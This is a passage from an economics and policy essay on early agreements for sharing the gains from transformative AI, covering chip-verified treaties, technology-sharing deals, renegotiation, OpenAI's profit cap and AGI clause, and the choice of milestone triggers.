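In their main example, U is 1.5 and R is 10%, so a country stays unless breaking the treaty would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. Their finding that a country with an 80% chance might still join requires different numbers, because with U at 1.5 the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%. Moorhouse's logarithmic utility implies a U of about 1.08 for an equal split, and that country would then join even if racing were perfectly safe. With square-root utility, U is about 1.42, and a 10% risk is not quite enough to make it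 join.

The model covers countries that still have to race after breaking the treaty. A country that had already won would face neither a rival nor a dangerous race, so it would leave the treaty whenever U was above 1. The chips therefore have to keep any country from reaching that position.

That would require inspectors to follow chips from the factory to the data centre, keep a register of both, and account for powerful chips made without the security processor. They would also test random samples. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. To guard against hidden flaws, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed.

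The two kinds of treaty would break in different ways. If the chips only provide proof, a country can quit suddenly, but its rivals can respond just as fast, so quitting gains it little. If the chips enforce the rules, no country can simply quit, but one that secretly got around the restrictions could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still locked. A stolen model is a problem under either treaty, because a thief might need to break into only one chip.

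Countries would also disagree about what the chips should guarantee. The countries behind would want to preserve the balance of power, which would mean asking the leader to give up much of its advantage. The leader would rather promise not to build anything that threatened its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie warn that this promise covers only the threats people can foresee. By the time someone invented a new threat, the countries behind might be too weak to object.

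### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes a deal that two countries could enforce themselves. The lagging country stops its own research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If the leader stops sharing or the other country resumes research, the race begins again. Under the deal, both countries save money, and there are fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology.

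In the model, whether both countries accept the deal depends on the gap between them, measured in discoveries. In an example where losing the race would be very damaging, a country one discovery behind refuses because it still has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both countries accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears being overtaken. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

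If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, a deal at a gap of two becomes impossible because the leader would rather race, although the country behind would accept a deal at any gap. A very large gap can prevent a race even without a deal, if the benefits of ordinary AI research are so small that a country with little chance of winning gives up.

Paying the other country in cash is often less reliable than sharing technology. A country that takes the money and stops research falls further behind, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. Once both countries foresee that the payments will stop, the one behind plans to resume racing before then, and the leader sees no point in paying at all. Shared technology keeps the other country close enough for its threat to race to be credible. Cash still works in some versions of the model, including some where technology sharing does not.

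Ideally, the leader could see whether its rival was doing research, and the rival could see whether the leader was hiding discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes survive when one of them can't. The rival may not find secret research worthwhile if transformative AI is still far away or accidents are likely. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can share one at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck it might have nothing left to share, and its rival could not tell this from cheating.

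The paper's main real-world example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for benefits that included access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty, several countries were close to being able to build a bomb, which gave the superpowers a reason to offer something in return, as the model predicts.

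The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is hard to interpret because alliances and security guarantees also discouraged countries from building weapons. The historian Swango denies that the treaty was a bargain in which countries agreed not to build weapons in return for civilian nuclear help, because the United States had not committed to helping members and did help some countries that stayed out. Some studies have found that countries that received such help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

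The leader in Stafford and Trager's model never shares the discovery that wins the race, which is the greater difficulty for an early sharing agreement. The other country gets a steady supply of older technology in exchange for giving up its chance of winning, and when transformative AI arrives, it suffers the full consequences of having lost. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted similar terms when they joined the nuclear treaty. They got help with reactors, while the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them.

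## What happens to early terms when a leader wants to rewrite them

A leader that dislikes an early sharing agreement can ask for better terms instead of leaving, as industrial countries did over seabed mining before the rules changed in their favour in 1994.

Economists use the word "renegotiation" for several situations. Two countries might both want a change, for example because one now needs electricity and the other needs chips, and a trade makes both better off. The leader might instead demand a larger share and threaten to stop paying if the other country refuses. Giving in only moves wealth from one country to the other. Or one country might break the rules and both might prefer to ignore it, because the agreed punishment would hurt them both, but ignoring a violation makes the next one more tempting.

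### When new terms could benefit both sides

Once the winner is known, an even split of the 10,000 units in Moorhouse's example requires the winner to pay the loser. Any other division would leave one of them with less than 5,000 units, so no change would benefit both. The winner can do better only by refusing to pay or threatening to refuse.

Both countries may appear to gain from a rewrite if the original terms are wasteful. Suppose two countries could produce 10,000 units in total, but they have agreed to grow in step, and the limits on growth reduce the total to 8,000, or 4,000 each. The leader could offer to drop the limits and give the other country 4,500 units. Both would be better off if the leader kept its promise. But the limits also stopped the leader from pulling ahead, and without them the other country would have only that promise to rely on. The weaker country may therefore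 be most at risk from offers that appear to benefit both.

### Punishments that neither side wants to carry out

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin asked which threats people would still believe if they could talk again after someone cheated. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 2. If both race, each gains nothing. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other loses 1.

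The countries might agree that if either one cheats, both will race forever. This threat would deter cheating as long as next year counted for at least a third as much as this year. But once someone had cheated, both would rather go back to gaining 2 a year, so they would probably agree to forget the violation. The threat would not deter a country that expects this.

Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if the parties never both prefer what the same agreement would give them in other circumstances. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same definition in the same year. Permanent racing doesn't meet it, but a different punishment does. The cheater holds back for a year while the other country races, and then both return to normal. The country that was cheated gains 3 that year instead of 2, so it will insist on the punishment. The cheater will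 accept the punishment if next year counts for more than a third as much as this year, because refusing would gain it 1 this year but lose it 3 next year.

In general, Farrell and Maskin found that sufficiently patient parties can sustain an agreement of this kind if there is a suitable punishment for each party. Each punishment must leave the cheater worse off than under the agreement, however the cheater responds, and the other party at least as well off as under the agreement. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon later found a wrong or missing step in the proof of this result. That does not affect the example above, where each country's incentives are easy to check directly.

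A decisive strategic advantage makes such a punishment impossible. If the leader can take all 10,000 units whatever the other country does, the other country cannot leave the leader with less than the 5,000 it would get by sharing.

The same problem could undermine Moorhouse's idea of an AI system that damages its own country if the government breaks the deal. Suppose the system would destroy 6,000 of a cheating winner's 10,000 units, while the loser would have 1 unit either way. The winner could offer the loser 500 units to help switch the system off. Both would prefer that to the destruction, so the loser would end up with 500 units instead of 5,000. A system that gave the 6,000 units to the loser would be safer, because the loser would have no reason to settle for less.

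*Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) describes a similar choice for cartels. Punishing a cheater with a price war hurts every member, so the members are tempted to overlook the violation. If the cheater has to pay the others a fine instead, the others gain by insisting on the fine. But the cheater will pay only if the others can punish a refusal without its cooperation.

### Contracts that the parties expect to change

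Companies can go to court to enforce a contract, but no contract can fully describe a technology that does not exist yet. In 1988 Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled a buyer and a seller who cannot specify in advance everything that will matter, so they expect to renegotiate. Each tends to invest too little beforehand because the other will get part of the benefit.

Suppose a company can spend $60 million adapting its software to a rival's future AI system. A contract promises it access on reasonable terms, and with access the adapted software will be worth $100 million. Once the system exists, the rival can argue about what is reasonable until it gets half of the $100 million. The company is left with $50 million, less than it spent. If it foresees this, it will not adapt the software, and the two companies will lose the $40 million gain they could have shared.

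Even a change that both sides want can do damage. Suppose a government promises a cautious AI lab $100 million if its model runs for a year without an accident, and careful work makes the chance of success 80%. With square-root utility, the lab values this promise as much as a guaranteed $64 million. After the lab has finished its safety work, the government could offer it a guaranteed $70 million instead. The lab would be better off, and the government would save $10 million on average. But if the lab expects to get $70 million whether or not it is careful, it has no reason to do the work. In 1990 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed that when an employer and an employee can change their contract in this way, no contract can ensure that the employee always works hard.

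### Losing power by keeping a promise first

A party can also weaken itself by carrying out its side of a deal before the other does. Raymond Vernon described this in 1971 in his work on multinational companies and their host countries, and his model is called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first deal favours the company, but its investments gradually become hostages. A company considering a mine can ask for low taxes because the government wants the investment. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot take it away, so the government can raise the taxes.

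A country that stopped its AI research in return for payments would be in the same position as the mining company, which is why Stafford and Trager found that such deals are often unreliable. Five years after signing, the country's best engineers might have moved abroad and its chips might be out of date, so the leader could offer it half the promised payments.

Parties who expect a leader to rewrite the terms behave differently from the start. *Expropriation and Control Rights* (Schnitzer, 1996) found that a foreign investor who expects the host country to take the investor's profits bit by bit may invest too little if the investor's bargaining position is weak, and too much if it is strong. A country that expected the leader to rewrite an AI deal might secretly keep a research team working. This would protect the country, but the leader would reasonably see it as cheating.

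The two sides could instead exchange small amounts at a time, so that neither risked much at any step. The trailing country might give up a tenth of its chips each time the leader handed over a tenth of what it owed. This would work only if no single step was large enough to decide the race.

### How expected rewriting affects the race

Suppose two rivals with equal chances of winning agree to split the prize evenly, but both expect the winner to rewrite the agreement. The table shows what the agreement is worth to each side when they sign, using Moorhouse's 10,000 units and logarithmic utility. The last column shows the fraction of the prize they have pooled in practice.

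| Winner's share after rewriting | Loser's share | Value of signing to each side | Fraction of prize pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,583 | 60% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 995 | 2% |

Racing without a deal is worth only 100 units to each side, so very cautious rivals should sign even if they expect the loser to get just 1% of the prize. But such a deal would do much less to slow the race. If the winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets 1,000, winning brings an extra 8,000, and rivals who care only about average payoffs have 80% as much reason to race as they would without a deal. The cautious rivals in the table would still slow down considerably, because with logarithmic utility the difference between winning and losing is only about a quarter as large as it would be without a deal.

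### Ways to protect the terms

Moorhouse suggests in the Forethought paper that the parties could limit the first deal to resources they are likely to use within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating again near the end of that period. Governments might find this easier to accept than a permanent settlement, especially if they do not fully trust the AI systems advising them. He mentions a possible precedent in the Antarctic Treaty, which allowed for a review after 30 years.

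He also warns that whoever is stronger when the deal expires will get better terms in the next one, which loses much of the benefit of agreeing early. In his model, if the parties always divide the surplus equally, a country that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90% before the new negotiations increases its share from 5,000 units to 6,989. Both sides might therefore race to be in the best position before the deal expires, and each would have a reason to start early in case the other already had. The deal might then collapse.

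Keeping the old terms in force until both sides agree to new ones would help. The two sides could still make changes that benefited both, but the stronger side would have to break the agreement openly to get more, instead of waiting for it to expire.

Another approach is to pay in advance, since a leader cannot easily take back what it has already handed over. But most of the wealth does not exist yet. In Moorhouse's example, a country that gave away everything it has today would cover only 0.2% of what it would owe if it won. The recipient could also spend the money on racing for the lead.

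Companies could exchange shares to make an early agreement harder for the leader to rewrite. If two companies swapped half of their stock, each would own half of whatever the winner earned, without the winner having to decide to pay. To keep the profits, the winner would have to dilute the other company's stake or move its best technology elsewhere, and shareholders can sue over such tactics. But antitrust authorities might object to competitors owning so much of each other. Shares are also weaker protection between countries, because the winner's government could freeze them and would control the courts that heard the complaint.

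The parties could also give outsiders a stake in the agreement. If the United States and China promised a tenth of the gains to other countries, those countries would have a reason to oppose any change that threatened their share. But they would have little reason to object if the leader took more from its rival and left theirs alone, and they would be no better able than the rival to resist a country with a decisive advantage.

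### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI promised to share the gains from AI by capping its investors' returns, but later rewrote that promise. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and that anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It expected to set lower limits for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated these limits with each investor, and Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits.

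Like the parties to an early sharing agreement, the first investors accepted these terms when nobody knew how successful OpenAI would be. OpenAI also left itself room to change them, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. Its *Our structure* explains that all owners now have ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

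Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, as an illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and employees collect $2 trillion in total. If the company turned out to be worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the caps but would now have $2.6 trillion plus the additional shares. On these numbers, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if the company is worth less than about $2.7 trillion. Investors gain most from the change if AI produces enormous profits, which is the case the caps were meant for.

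OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), argued reasonably for the change in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressing that the nonprofit now had access to major resources before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. The Foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. It already owns its shares, so it no longer has to wait for the company to exceed the caps.

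Investors also had strong leverage to demand new terms. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the money promised by SoftBank, Thrive and others depended on the restructuring. It also reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. The new terms were partly a concession to investors who could withhold money, but the nonprofit may also have benefited, because its stake is worth more if the company can raise capital.

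### What the regulators obtained

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the company, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California persuaded it not to. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity."

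Delaware required that the OpenAI Foundation keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the company from releasing a model.

The California Attorney General (2025) obtained similar terms, but they have limits. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of stock, which its own board may give up. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, which leaves time to go to court but is not a veto. Neither state set a minimum for the Foundation's share of the company, so the conditions protect its control better than its financial stake. California also had its own interests in the agreement, whose first term keeps OpenAI's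 headquarters in the state.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to intervene to protect the nonprofit's claim. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed their petition as based on serious misconceptions. After the settlement, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought it had many weaknesses. One obvious weakness was that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although both states required more separation within a year.

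Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. In June, OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential papers that would allow it to sell shares to the public.

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all its wealth is still tied to OpenAI's value. At the end of 2025 it had $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of those assets. Its giving has since increased. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved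 $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million over the previous eight months.

### How much this says about rivals

OpenAI's cap lasted less than seven years, and the company dropped it before building the technology that was supposed to make it matter. This is a bad sign for other promises that a company makes on its own, such as a Windfall Clause, particularly if the company still needs money from investors who would prefer not to share.

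The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about agreements between rivals. Largely the same people ran OpenAI and the charity that was supposed to receive the excess profits. A rival company would have had its own directors and lawyers, and would probably have demanded more for giving up its claim. Two governments would also bargain hard, but no attorney general would review their new terms. OpenAI also needed investors' money and regulators' consent, which gave both groups some power over the result, while a country with a decisive advantage would need neither.

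The 2019 announcement did include one pledge about rivals, that OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if OpenAI's own investors received nothing, to avoid a race that made it hard to put safety first. The pledge comes from OpenAI's charter, which the company promised California it would publish. But OpenAI can decide which organisations share its values, so no rival could safely rely on the pledge.

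## Terms that change when AI reaches agreed milestones

Parties have less need to rewrite a deal if they have already agreed what will happen when circumstances change. Economists call such a deal a contingent contract, because its terms depend on events that the parties can check later. A basic early sharing agreement is already contingent, since who pays depends on who wins. The parties could also make the size of the payments, or the limits on their research, depend on milestones such as a level of profit or an AI system's test score.

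### Signing in spite of different forecasts

Suppose lab A has invented a training method that may not work on larger models, and lab B wants exclusive rights to it. If the method works, it will be worth $7 billion to lab A and $10 billion to lab B, which has more chips. If it fails, it will be worth nothing. Lab A puts the chance of success at 80%, so it expects to make $5.6 billion by keeping the method. Lab B puts the chance at 30%, so it will pay at most $3 billion. No fixed price suits both labs, even though lab B could make better use of the method.

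They can still agree if lab B pays only when the method works. With a payment of $8.5 billion, lab A expects to receive $6.8 billion on average, and lab B expects an average profit of $450 million. Any payment between $7 billion and $10 billion would suit both, and neither has to persuade the other about the odds.

Such terms also discourage labs from exaggerating. If lab A privately thought the method had only a 10% chance of success, the promise of $8.5 billion would be worth just $850 million to it, and it would probably ask for cash in advance. Rivals usually have little reason to believe each other's claims about unreleased technology, but a lab's claims are more credible if it accepts payment only on success.

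### How a jointly owned AI would settle bets

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) is about how an AI should act when its two owners have different goals and different expectations about what will happen. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, but neither cares about the colour.

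If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second robot, which in effect settles a bet between them on the cake's color.

Critch and Russell proved a general rule for any arrangement that cannot be improved for one owner without making it worse for the other, as each judges it. The AI must give each owner a priority proportional to

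starting weight × probability the owner gave to what the AI has since observed

The owner whose beliefs prove more accurate gains priority over time. If the owners have the same beliefs, their priorities never change, as in the case Harsanyi described.

Suppose two labs with logarithmic utility apply the rule to Moorhouse's 10,000 units, starting with equal weights. Lab A thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028, and lab B thinks the chance is 40%. If it happens, lab A's weight will be twice lab B's, and lab A will get 6,667 units. If it doesn't, lab B's weight will be three times lab A's, and lab A will get 2,500. Lab A values this deal at 5,479 units and lab B at 5,422, so both prefer it to a guaranteed 5,000.

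The bet preserves most of the insurance, because the losing lab still gets 2,500 units. But an AI that settled many bets could leave one owner with very little. If lab A gave each of five events an 80% chance, lab B gave each 40%, and all five happened, lab A's weight would be 32 times lab B's, and lab B would get about 300 units.

Bets on who will win do more direct damage. If each rival is 80% sure of winning, the rule gives the winner 8,000 units and the loser 2,000. Each rival values this deal at 6,063 units, close to the 6,091 that each of two equally optimistic rivals in the earlier example wanted before signing without waiting. But an observer who thought the odds were even would value it at only 4,000, less than the 5,000 each side would get from an even split. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the two sides like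 the deal for reasons that can't both be right. The winner would also get 6,000 units more than the loser, which would bring back much of the pressure to race.

The rule therefore undoes part of the insurance, and it undoes more when the rivals are more confident. They could limit this loss by betting only on events that have little to do with who wins, and by guaranteeing each side a minimum. If the two labs that disagree about 2028 guaranteed each other at least 3,000 units, both would still prefer the deal to an even split.

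The result also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. A rival that is eager to bet may know something the other side doesn't, as in the dice game between Alice and Bob. A country that had lost every bet would also have a strong reason to leave, and Critch and Russell say their rule could help negotiations succeed only if the parties remain willing to honour the contract once the bets are settled.

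### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, the best-known milestone contract for AI profits, uses a fixed scale so that it doesn't rely on predictions about the future. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a company's donations should depend on how large its profits are compared with the world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket.

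| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2.412 trillion it owes 1%, or $24 billion, and on the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

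In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and only the Saudi state oil company had reached the second bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third. With world output now at roughly $120 trillion, the 20% rate would start at about $1.2 trillion in annual profits.

They gave several reasons for this design. The brackets are tied to world output so that a profit counts as a windfall only if it is large for its time. The total owed rises smoothly, so a company never gains by earning less. The 1% rate is about what large American companies already give to charity. It would give everyone practice while little is at stake and make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

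The clause also depends on companies signing early. Directors must act in their company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows the promise because a windfall is unlikely, which makes the expected cost low. If a company had a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, the promise would cost it $4.9 billion on average. At 20% it would cost $98 billion, and shareholders might well object. One variant would therefore require less from companies that were already more likely to succeed.

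The windfall clause is weak insurance between rivals because the money goes to good causes rather than to the companies that lost, and the payments are modest. A company would give away 18% of its profits if they equalled 10% of world output, and 44% if they equalled 50%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a race in which companies sometimes had to pledge the whole prize to remove the danger.

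### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract whose terms would change if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover it.

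The definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was too vague for a deal worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how it changed. In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed that a system would count as AGI only if it could generate the maximum total profits OpenAI's earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. That gave Microsoft some protection but left room for argument, because a system might be capable of earning $100 billion long before it had earned any money.

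Accounts of what Microsoft stood to lose also differ. A source cited by The Decoder said Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access.

OODA Loop reports that OpenAI's executives later thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft pushed to remove the clause even though it would lose nothing if AGI never came, probably because the contract depended on a declaration that OpenAI controlled. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would use a high-performing model to declare AGI too early.

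In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods. The revenue share was reportedly about 20%, so if OpenAI had annual sales of $50 billion, verification would have saved it about $10 billion a year. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel or what definition of AGI it would use.

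OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the AGI definition and process had not changed, but they dropped both in an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

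The two companies replaced the milestone with calendar dates and a cap, which anyone can check. Dates are a poor substitute in a deal between rivals because nobody knows when one of them might take a permanent lead. The companies could also rely on a board, a court system and a valuable working relationship, and they still could not make an AGI trigger last.

### A deadline missed by 36 days

Drug companies have much more experience with milestones. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019 for about $74 billion, nobody could be sure what Celgene's unapproved drugs were worth. Celgene's shareholders therefore received cash, Bristol shares and a contingent value right, which would pay $9 for each share they had owned if American regulators approved three drugs by certain dates. These rights would have paid about $6.4 billion in total.

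Regulators approved the first drug nine months before its deadline and the third five days before. They approved the second, a cancer treatment called liso-cel, on February 5, 2021, 36 days after its deadline. All three approvals had to be on time, so the holders received nothing.

Bristol had promised to make "diligent efforts", meaning roughly the effort it would normally make for a similar product. A trustee for the holders sued in 2021, arguing that Bristol had deliberately moved slowly. Bristol denied this, and the pandemic had delayed the regulators' factory inspections. In 2024 a judge dismissed the case because the trustee had not been properly appointed, without deciding whether Bristol had tried hard enough.

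The all-or-nothing deadline made the dispute far more bitter than necessary. If the payment had instead fallen by 1% for each day of delay, the holders would have received $5.76 a share, and Bristol would have saved only $64 million with each extra day. AI rivals could also use a sliding scale, as the Windfall Clause does with profits. They would also need to monitor whoever had to pay, since a lab that would owe money once its model reached a certain capability could delay a release or train the model to do badly on the test.

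### Choosing a trigger

The parties need a milestone that outsiders can check, that neither side can easily manipulate, and that is reached before one side is too powerful to hold to the deal. No obvious candidate does well on all three criteria.

| Trigger | How easy it is to check | How a party could manipulate it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Easy, from audited accounts | Spend the money on growth | Probably too late |
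| Revenue | Easy, from audited accounts | Use the AI internally instead of selling it | Late |
| Benchmark score | Easy, if outsiders run the test | Train for the test, or hide the best model | Early, but the test may stop being useful |
| Computing power | Possible with inspections | Hide chips, or train more efficiently | Before training begins |
| Research speed-up | Hard, because it needs internal data | Choose or withhold the data | Near the critical time |

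Profits are a suitable basis for deciding how much a winner should pay, but a poor warning that a lab is gaining a decisive lead. In 2024 OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. A lab could gain such a lead while losing money, particularly if it used its best AI for research instead of selling it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using a company's market value instead. It would rise as soon as investors expected large profits, and the company could not easily push it down without angering its shareholders. But the company might then owe money it had not yet earned, so it might have to pay in shares.

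Benchmarks give earlier warning, but they can go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Governments that checked once a year could have found a score far below any sensible trigger at one meeting and a nearly perfect score at the next. Epoch also revised the problems between those dates, so a contract would have to specify which version counted. Even a perfect score might be the wrong signal, since GPT-6 Astra was still behind Anthropic's model on software engineering.

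A broader measure, such as perplexity, might last longer. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity to set the limits, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity has no pass mark, and a lab can calculate it with little computation.

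Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its AI became more powerful. This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, though it matters less if the parties also test what models can do. The exchange is still encouraging because two close rivals publicly compared figures and discussed how to measure a limit.

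Inspectors can check a limit on computing power before anyone trains a model, by counting chips. OpenAI and Microsoft used such a limit in their 2025 agreement, which restricted the size of the models Microsoft could train if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. One just low enough to cover GPT-5 would have missed DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation.

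The speed of AI research is closest to what the parties fear, since a lab that improves much faster than its rivals may soon be impossible to catch. It is also the hardest to measure. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the method that if a contract's terms had changed when research speed doubled, each side could have cited a credible analysis to support its position.

The parties could reasonably use different triggers for different purposes. An uncertain early signal, such as a benchmark result or a speed-up in research, is good enough to require more inspections or a meeting, because a false alarm would do little harm. Large payments need a trigger that accountants can verify, even if it comes later.

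### A trigger for negotiations

A milestone can also trigger a meeting of governments. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI development for one month once AI crosses a threshold, and to holding an international convention during the pause. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had crossed it. Any country that verifiably paused its own development could send delegates. They would draft treaties on issues such as limiting AI development, dividing new resources on Earth and in space, protecting democracy, and the possible rights of digital beings.

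The threshold has to come before the greatest dangers and before one country is irreversibly ahead, but late enough for delegates to use advanced AI to help them deliberate. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand would spare governments an argument about whether the moment had come. Pausing for a month is a small sacrifice for a country that is five to nine months ahead, especially if its rivals must pause too.

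But the convention would probably come late for dividing the gains. If AI were close to transforming the world economy, the delegates would know much more about who was likely to win, and the favourite would demand more than it would have accepted at even odds. A month is also very little time to negotiate, even with AI advisers. The Uruguay Round of trade talks took more than seven years. Governments could make the task easier by settling the basic shares now and leaving the convention to decide how to put them into effect.

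## What treaties on the seabed, the Moon and Antarctica show about agreeing early

Governments have tried agreeing to share first and working out the details later. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, before anyone had mined it commercially. More than fifty years later, commercial mining still hasn't begun, so no country has received a share of the proceeds, and the United States is considering applications to mine outside the UN system. Treaties on Antarctica and outer space from the same period required less of their members and have lasted better.

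### Young's veil of uncertainty

Countries agree on rules for some shared problems and fail to agree on rules for similar ones. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, tried to explain why with a model he called institutional bargaining, in which self-interested governments look for rules that all of them can accept. International rules usually cover many situations over many years, so a government can't easily tell how they will affect it. Young called this a veil of uncertainty, a phrase he took from James Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan. The veil is partial, as it is for people writing a constitution. The less governments can foresee about their own position, the more reason they have to choose terms they could accept in any position.

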